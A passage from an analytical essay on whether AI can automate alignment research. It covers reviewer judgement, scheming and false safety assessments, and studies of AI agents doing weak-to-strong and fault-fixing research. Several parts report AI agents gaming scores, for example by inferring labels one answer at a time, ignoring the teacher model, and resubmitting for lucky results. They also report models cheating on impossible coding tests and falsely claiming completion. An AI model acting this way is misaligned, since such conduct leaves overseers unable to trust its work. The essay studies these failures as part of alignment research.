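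Unsolved problems are also weak evidence that some problems are beyond human ability. Until Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people could reasonably have suspected that no human could. AI systems have begun to solve open mathematical problems, but people might have found the same proofs if they had more time.

Problems have often looked hopeless until somebody had the right idea, which is one reason for optimism about alignment. The fact that it is confusing now doesn't show that it is beyond people. But we are much more likely to remember the hopeless-looking problems that people solved than the ones they gave up on.

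### Replies from Perez and Ngo

Two other researchers McKenzie interviewed disagreed with Soares about the danger, for different reasons. Ethan Perez questioned whether useful alignment work requires so much intelligence that the system doing it must be misaligned or seek power. He thought it was unclear whether AI systems would become useful for alignment before or after they became deceptive. He said the models of 2022 could talk competently about deception without being deceptive themselves. He wanted researchers to build tools that could use more powerful models as they became available.

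Perez's remark about the models of 2022 now needs some qualification, since Abdulhai and colleagues later found that models misled their conversation partners in about a quarter of turns. But Perez was concerned with systems that strategically deceive their developers, and a model telling a house buyer that a small house is spacious is not evidence of that.

Richard Ngo was very uncertain how dangerous the first AI systems capable of *superhuman* alignment research would be, though he tended to think they would be much less power-seeking than people are. He hardly considers using AI to align later AI a plan, because it will happen by default. He thinks the useful question is which alignment methods will best help to align the systems that do this later work. He thinks ordinary alignment research now is the way to prepare, because it gives those systems a foundation to build on.

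Perez doubts that the work requires dangerous ability, while Ngo is willing to consider superhuman ability but doubts that it would come with dangerous aims. Ngo's reply matters more if the work needs insight that no human has. If the insight is only rare, Perez's reply may be enough, since some people can do excellent research without threatening humanity.

One alignment researcher had hoped to use language models for alignment without much danger, because they were useful without appearing to choose actions for their consequences. The researcher later decided that this hope had overlooked what useful *superhuman* work requires, which is that a system facing new obstacles must model why its actions lead to certain results and choose them for that reason. This is a serious objection to relying on superhuman models that lack goals. It also applies in part to a model that predicts human researchers,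 because they choose experiments this way, although the goals it would reproduce are human ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares have not become more optimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt makes sense whether the insight is rare or beyond everyone, since it gives people time to find the insight in the first case and, in the second, keeps developers from building a system that nobody could align.

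## Telling good alignment research from bad

A halt would give people time to look for the missing insight, but they would also have to recognise it when someone found it, and Yudkowsky doubts that the field could. Alignment research might therefore be short of judgement as well as researcher hours and insight. If people cannot tell sound work from unsound work, extra hours produce more of both, and even a brilliant solution goes unnoticed among the mistakes.

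### Why good reviewers can accept mostly bad work

Suppose a predictor writes 100,000 alignment proposals, and one in 1,000 is sound. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound proposals and only 5% of the unsound ones. They accept 90 of the 100 sound proposals, but they also accept 4,995 of the 99,900 unsound ones. The chance that an accepted proposal is sound is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.018$$

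So an accepted proposal is almost 18 times as likely to be sound as one picked at random, but more than 98% of accepted proposals are unsound. Running the predictor for ten times as long doesn't change that percentage, and it leaves people with 900 sound proposals mixed in with 49,950 unsound ones.

If reviewers' mistakes were independent, the share of approved proposals that are sound would rise to about 24% after two reviews and 85% after three. But people who learned the subject from the same papers tend to miss the same things. If one unsound proposal in 100 contains a mistake that every reviewer would miss, more reviews can never raise the share above about 9%. Picking the best of many drafts has the same weakness, since a draft may seem the most convincing because its mistake is hard to spot.

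These numbers are only an illustration. In the research on deceptive language models, a reviewer can repeat the training and measure the result, so they will probably see if a method does not work. It is much less clear how often reviewers would accept a bad definition of what it means for a mouse to have a goal.

The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests measuring how good reviewers are by giving AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs in a blind test and seeing whether they catch the flaws. If they miss fairly simple ones, we should not expect them to catch complicated ones. The post's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might. Even if reviewers did well, the test would cover only the kinds of flaw the experimenters knew how to plant.

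### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) makes the best-known argument that judgement is the main shortage. It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a while explaining that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

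Wentworth expects something like this to happen by default when people outsource thinking they could not do themselves. A well-meaning expert may ignore the confused request and guess wrongly what the client wants. A less scrupulous one may deliver something that looks right and hide the problems. The client and expert may also wrongly believe they have understood each other. Most proposals for automating alignment research try to make the AI a better expert, which does not address the client's part in these failures.

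In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. The model is a predictor, so it continues with the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model never tried to work out whether people would be happy, so the absence of deception is no reason to believe the answer.

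Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. Developers now train their models to answer questions, which makes this mistake less likely. The general worry remains, because people can still run a correct test and misunderstand the result.

The sketch is also too optimistic, because its client is already dealing with a competent and honest expert. Wentworth thinks an ignorant client is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems, as to hire an expert like that. He quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argues that a company without good taste can't fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, because it would not recognise one.

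People who use a predictor have to tell good research from bad when they choose whose work to predict. The "ARC Technical Report" label made GPT-3.5 write more like a specialist, but only someone who knows the subject could tell whether the model was predicting a real specialist's work or a good imitation of it. Training on human ratings does not solve this problem, because raters who can't recognise expert thinking can't reliably reward it.

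People usually fix such problems after seeing what went wrong. That does not work if the client never notices the mistake. This is the most serious step in the argument because more attempts may not help.

Better interfaces could prevent some mistakes. In a story Wentworth retells, pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident, because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the end of the gear lever solved the problem. But someone had to know which mistake pilots were making before they could fix it, and the designer of an interface for alignment research would likewise need to know a lot about alignment.

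He therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to get better at it themselves, especially the parts about AI systems much smarter than people. He doesn't expect anyone to become a full expert soon, because no such systems exist to practise on. But partial knowledge still helps. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to ask what the model was doing if it wasn't lying.

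### Is checking easier than doing?

The first objection in the comments was that this argument would also rule out ordinary delegation. People successfully outsource thinking all the time, and most office jobs consist of it. This works because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

Wentworth replied that most successful outsourcing has some other explanation. Often the buyer could have done the job themselves, or is buying a standard product such as a simple will. Sometimes the buyer only wants to keep up appearances. He thinks the remaining cases usually work because experts can catch one another's mistakes. For example, patients can easily mistake a placebo for an effective treatment, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work.

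The objector answered that no single person could design an iPhone or an airliner. Wentworth said the person in charge only needs to be able to do any individual piece of the work, and that companies without such a person make much worse products. I doubt this is the main explanation. An airline can find out how much fuel a plane uses and how often it breaks down without employing anyone who could design an engine.

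One commenter argues that a non-expert can outsource a project if it is easy to see whether the result works. John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, without understanding rockets. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody at the time had a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked. An aligned superintelligence is more like the vaccine, since we have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

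A buyer who can see that a product has failed may still not know how to get a better one. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid someone to write an app for tracking customers, and it was slow and full of bugs. He could see the problems but couldn't tell which programmer would do better, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app. A company that deploys a misaligned superintelligence may not get even a second attempt.

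Someone else joked that Wentworth's argument would prove that no problem has solutions that are easier to check than to find, contrary to what most computer scientists believe. Wentworth answered that computer scientists avoid the usual difficulty by starting with a formal statement of the problem. They don't have to ask whether that statement matches what anyone wants, which is most of the question in the mouse example.

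The argument also seems to rule out hiring human researchers. If people can check a solution, it should not matter whether a person or an AI wrote it, and if they can't, they have no reason to trust a person's solution either. Wentworth largely accepts this for any given moment, but says human expertise can grow. A proposal that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate after people have studied the problem for five years. This is a good reason to train more human experts, but not to prefer human proposals to equally good ones from a machine.

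Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but may not have this evidence about an AI. They may therefore need to check the AI's work more thoroughly than an equally able colleague's. But he also notes that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment by themselves must already think that people can recognise a good solution from another person.

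A later reviewer of Wentworth's post similarly argues that if checking were not generally easier than inventing, someone who had fully solved alignment would be no better at persuading others than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer finds this implausible, and so do I, at least if the others have plenty of time. But the reviewer also imagines a reckless company that asks its own AI about alignment and carries out the overconfident plan it gets back, choosing not to check the plan even though it could.

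### How people evaluate different kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research by how people check it, and thinks they check some kinds much better than others. Projects are easiest to judge when the main question is whether a number went up or down, such as the rate at which a model deceives people. Normal science is harder, because people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data, but he thinks humanity has a good record of doing this. He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record with conceptual research, which people can judge only by argument, and that disagreements in fields like philosophy and futurism last much longer than those in normal science.

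Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how others can check it, not on how clever the idea is. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count, because other physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

One critic replied that normal science depends more on conceptual judgement than this suggests. He had found two measurements of how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about one millisecond and about ten. Both may be repeatable, but he thinks one team was measuring something else, which repeating the experiments would never reveal.

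Carlsmith answered that scientists could probably test that explanation once someone had suggested it, but the critic was more worried about cases in which nobody suggests it. A reader can usually check an AI's report that a paper has overlooked something, but can't confirm a report that nothing is missing without redoing the search. Alignment researchers need the second kind of report, because a safety argument can fail if it overlooks something that could go wrong.

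People can also evaluate a piece of work by where it came from. A reader could judge a string theory textbook by following the physics, or by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same alibi would be very weak evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could easily invent it. Similarly, a brilliant paper is weaker evidence if its author could write an equally brilliant one for a false conclusion.

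AI systems can help with both kinds of evaluation. "Scalable oversight" means using AI to judge work that people would struggle to judge alone. A team might divide a hard question into easier ones, or listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides. Carlsmith is unsure how much this can help. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AI debates.

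Researchers can also study how an AI behaves on easier tasks. For example, they could train it on physics problems of difficulty level 1, test it on level 2, and use the results to predict how it will do on level 3, where nobody can check the answers. A commenter pointed out that the AI might have learned to give either correct answers or answers that people find convincing. These would be the same at levels 1 and 2, where people can tell whether an answer is correct, but they might differ at level 3.

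### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can check it, and then using huge amounts of it to find trustworthy ways to evaluate conceptual research. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, including methods no person has thought of.

In one such experiment, developers would keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If they succeeded with one method of oversight but not another, that would be evidence for the first method. In another experiment, researchers would write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI help makes those people better at noticing them. To study judgement about the future, researchers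 could ask an AI about events after its training data ends, or about what will happen next in a simulated society.

All these experiments have a known answer, so they would measure how often reviewers pass sound and unsound work. I had to make up those rates for the 100,000 proposals. I think such experiments are the most promising way to solve Wentworth's problem, because they let people learn how far to trust a method of oversight without first becoming experts in everything they use it on.

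The weakest step is generalising from questions with known answers to questions without them. A method that helps people find planted mistakes in philosophy may not help them find a mistake that the whole field shares. Carlsmith replies that people only need to recognise research at the level of the best human experts, not the truth itself, and that philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. Recognising good work may be enough to build an alignment MVP, but it would not be enough to decide which of fifty respectable definitions of a goal a company should use in a safety test.

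The plan also assumes that the AI is not deliberately manipulating the experiments. If it were, it could behave well on every task that people can grade and badly on the rest.

### Honest AI systems and false safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues warn that the plan to have each AI system help people study its successor could fail even if no AI sabotages anything. At each step, the developers combine all the research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). This assessment could be convincing but far too optimistic.

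Good alignment research is hard to tell from bad partly because developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what this evidence implies about the powerful system.

Scientists have often made such judgements badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, though they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. The mistake killed no one, and later work corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes in time, because developers may deploy a misaligned system first.

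An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose we start with a 50% chance that it is scheming, and each result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds that it isn't scheming by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

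Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the persona selection model, and that after reading them we still think there is a 10% chance that this model is wrong and the results are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

This is about fifty times higher than the first answer. A hundred more papers based on the same model would hardly change it. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research are likely to be harder to catch:

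- Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. The training removes mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test. A person would be unlikely to do that.
- Copies of an AI share the same weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of different people.
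- AI systems can produce far more research. Reviewers have less time for each paper, and there are many more hidden connections between papers for them to miss.
- The argument that a superintelligence is safe may depend on concepts that no human can follow.

The first reason seems strongest to me, because it doesn't depend on guesses about future systems. It also implies that the 5% in the 100,000-proposal example would get worse with training, as the AI learned which mistakes get past reviewers. The danger increases when AI systems start inventing their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure affects all later work that tries to improve it.

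There is some evidence that current systems try to look successful when they are not. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. They admit that people can easily catch many of these errors today. The rates show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how often a false result would survive careful review. The paper is an argument about what could go wrong and does not estimate how likely it is.

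A model trained only to predict what human researchers would write would avoid some of these problems. Its mistakes should be more like the ones people make, and nobody would have trained it to win approval. But developers would still run many copies of it and ask them for far more research than anyone could read.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think the usual remedies are ready. Developers could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones, but the training may not help if those tests don't measure honesty. Developers could also divide a safety assessment into smaller questions. People would still have to decide how relevant each experiment is, though, and there is no good method yet for combining answers that depend on each other.

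One of the more original suggestions is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of the same information as possible. A second AI would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would be their score. People could then read three papers carefully instead of skimming 300. This would make the research easier to read, but the new studies could still preserve a false conclusion.

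### Choosing the right question

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that judgement is already the main bottleneck. He expected AI to do nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment, such as running an experiment with given settings, within 6–12 months of March 2026. Anthropic has since reported that its automated researchers' best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. As AI takes over this work, the remaining tasks are deciding which directions matter and turning vague concerns into precise questions, which he calls formalisation.

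One of Africa's examples is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that someone could write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but a person still has to decide which one captures the concern. He expects this kind of help to make formalisation perhaps twice as productive, and he doesn't expect a larger change within 18 months (by about September 2027).

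This is mostly a shortage of judgement rather than insight. If people needed a definition that nobody could think of, twenty bad suggestions would be useless, but Africa thinks the suggestions are useful and the hard part is choosing among them. If so, a few people with good judgement could direct a great deal of automated work, so he wants funders to pay for such people instead of more programmers.

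His evidence is limited. Three of the five research agendas he discusses state explicitly that the right precise questions have not been found. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, and he has low confidence in some of his recommendations.

His 18-month forecast could also underestimate AI. Africa reports that the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest mathematics problems in the FrontierMath set, up from about 10% a few months earlier. People can check the answers to mathematical problems, so this is weak evidence about judgement. But he also says that a new way of checking alignment claims, or a sudden general improvement in reasoning, could make formalisation much easier to automate.

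### Checking work that is better than ours

It might seem that better research would solve the problem, since more of it would be correct. That is partly true. If the share of sound proposals rises from one in 1,000 to one in 10 and the reviewers stay the same, two thirds of the accepted proposals are sound. But an author who writes better solutions can probably also make more convincing mistakes. The table shows how much this matters if reviewers always pass 90% of the sound proposals:

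| Sound proposals among those written | Accepted proposals that are sound, if reviewers pass 5% of unsound ones | If they pass 50% | If they pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 64% | 50% |

In the last column, reviewers accept good and bad work equally often, so their approval doesn't help tell the two apart. A research team whose proposals are sound half the time is extremely good by normal standards. But if nobody outside the team can find its mistakes, anyone who acts on one of its safety proposals has a 50% chance of acting on an unsound one.

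A senior researcher can usually find the flaws when a predictor writes what a typical researcher would write. At the level of the best living researcher, only a few people can check the work, and they are busy. Near the max-human level, perhaps no one could have written the work, although able readers could still follow it given enough time and a good explanation. So even for human-level work, quality can rise faster than people's ability to check it.

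Superhuman work can still be checkable. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have discovered, and experimenters can test a training method without understanding how an AI produced it. A superhuman argument is harder to check when it concerns something nobody can test, such as why a new system will stay safe when it is far more capable than people. If people can't understand the argument's steps, reviewers may reject a correct argument or accept a false one, and rereading it won't reveal their mistake, so they would have to decide whether to trust the system that wrote it.

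## What AI systems have done as alignment researchers

AI agents have now done enough research to test some of these arguments. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, agents beat human researchers on alignment problems with a numerical score. In a study by an outside group, agents failed on research questions that had no score. None of these agents was a pure predictor of what human researchers would write, because developers had trained all the underlying models further, and the Anthropic agents also revised their methods after each score. The results show what cheap AI labour can do, but they are only indirect evidence about such a predictor.

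### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model teaches a strong one. The weak model looks at pairs of chatbot answers and labels the one it thinks people would prefer. Many of its labels are wrong, and the strong model has to learn from them anyway. Researchers want methods that make the student better than its teacher, and they measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

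$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of a student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student then scores 0 for being right 60% of the time and 1 for 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best score was 0.23, which in this example would mean an accuracy of 64.6%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing their own methods, running experiments, and sharing results and code with each other. They reached 0.97, which would mean an accuracy of 79.4%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work, or $22 an hour.

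Speed explains little of this gain, since five days is not much less than seven. The number of hours worked explains more, because the agents put in about seven times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked eight-hour days. The agents also had a freer task, because they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. So 0.23 does not measure what two good researchers could have invented in 800 hours.

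Some of the agents' ideas were new, at least in combination. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples where the teacher's labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the text. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They could still understand all the methods, and they spent far less time checking them than inventing them would have taken.

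The researchers improved the results a lot by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or looking at the model's internals. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. This fits the worry that copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas.

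The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the best result, so 0.97 probably overstates how well their methods work. Their results on other tasks are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which is still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code.

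Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, whereas the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues tested only one method and used a simple way of reading off the model's preferences, so this is only weak evidence that the agents' ideas do not work on large models.

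The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, or worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

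Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. The study supports this for problems where testing a bad idea takes an hour or two of computing and the score shows that it was bad.

### Ten faults and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues gave the newer Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had to improve a small open model with about half an hour of training per method, and they could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

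Chen and colleagues scored the agents' methods on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They report best scores ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with deception at 82%.

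The researchers kept one further benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most conversations with an AI auditor that makes up new scenarios. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on people choosing several good benchmarks beforehand.

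The improvements may have made the model worse in other ways. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run,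 not counting the training.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents tested about 150 methods for each fault, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. The scoring was also very hard on anyone with only one try, since a single benchmark that failed to improve made the whole score zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction.

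Trying more ideas could by itself produce a gap like this. There were roughly four human ideas for each fault. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 independent ideas should be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The agents' ideas were far from independent, but the agents could also build on whatever had scored well.

The agents seem to have won mostly by trying many competent variations on human research and measuring each one, with little sign that deeper ideas helped. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that people had already published. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Without their survey of published research, the agents' score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although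 this compares only one run with another.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original by rejecting any method an AI judge rated too familiar. The winning methods then got higher novelty ratings than the human ideas. In the auditor's conversations, the new method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

In another experiment, 30 teams of agents started from a researcher's idea and 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests the agents could find a reasonable starting point by themselves, but not that human ideas were useless, since all the agents read human papers first. The result is harder to reconcile with the April study, where vague hints from people helped a great deal. Perhaps surveying published research helped these agents in the same way.

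A smaller test is relevant to the plan for each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for a small step up in ability. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and Anthropic's own training has to deal with much more than these ten faults.

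Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of these methods won. The count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

### Research questions without a score

Both of these studies came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and tested the company's own models on problems that suited them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a task less suited to it. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus a computing budget, to write its own paper on each question. One of the original paper's authors then graded it.

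The first question, which is close to alignment research, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

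Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no method of that kind could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

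More hours would probably not have saved these papers, because both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. In about 15 rounds of revision, an AI reviewer available to the agents never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors would call it faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon a first approach.

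The researchers repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes. Sol used a real dataset, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial ones. But Sol spent its whole budget in about two days and had little left to test its best idea.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. These caveats don't make the papers good, but another team might have chosen questions that suited the agents better.

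Chen and colleagues used the same Claude model as Kirgis and colleagues, so the contrast comes from the task and the set-up. One difference is the score. Another is that Chen and colleagues could pick the best of about 150 methods, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for one finished paper on each question. Perhaps one paper in 150 would have been good, but someone would have had to read them all to find it. A reliable AI reviewer could do that. The reviewer Kirgis and colleagues used rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

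The post *Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic about scoring open-ended research. It points out that progress is already measurable in several areas of alignment, including weak-to-strong training and automated audits. In other areas, researchers could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it was hard to exploit. This might work well for the research on deceptive language models, but less well for the dispute about the mouse, where people disagree about what a marking scheme should reward.

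AI companies have also published claims about how much their models help with in-house research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the model's 81-page safety document does not mention this. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. These claims may well be true, and they do not conflict with the two rejections because they concern work that people had already decided was worth doing.

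### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics combines features of both kinds of task. Looking for a proof is open-ended, but a computer can check a finished proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Checking matters because people have made false claims about AI and mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

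AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured how often AI systems fail at such problems, which company announcements rarely mention. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, sometimes with a larger budget, and it solved three more.

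| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

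Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always in less than a day, so those solutions don't look like lucky hits among a huge number of guesses. Extra attempts did help with the other three problems it solved, but Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. Altogether, spending about 11 times the cost of the original test raised the number of problems solved from two to five. The problem mattered more than the number of attempts, so these results depend on research quality as well as volume.

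It is less clear that the quality is better than human. Erdős's problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property and can be extended by doubling, but its largest number then grows quickly. Erdős conjectured that no other set of the same size could have a largest number smaller by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that for any constant factor, some sets beat it. Bloom found the proof more natural after reinterpreting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

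This result is clearly better than the best existing text on the problem, but that does not mean it is beyond the max-human level. Astra's disproof for problem 74 is elementary, so people could presumably have found it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains an important new idea.

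A model may also benefit from having read about every branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI solved a problem using a branch nobody had successfully applied to it before, and that mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within days. Someone who knew both fields might have had the same good idea, but few people know enough fields to make such connections often.

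### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Progress since then has been quick. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October.

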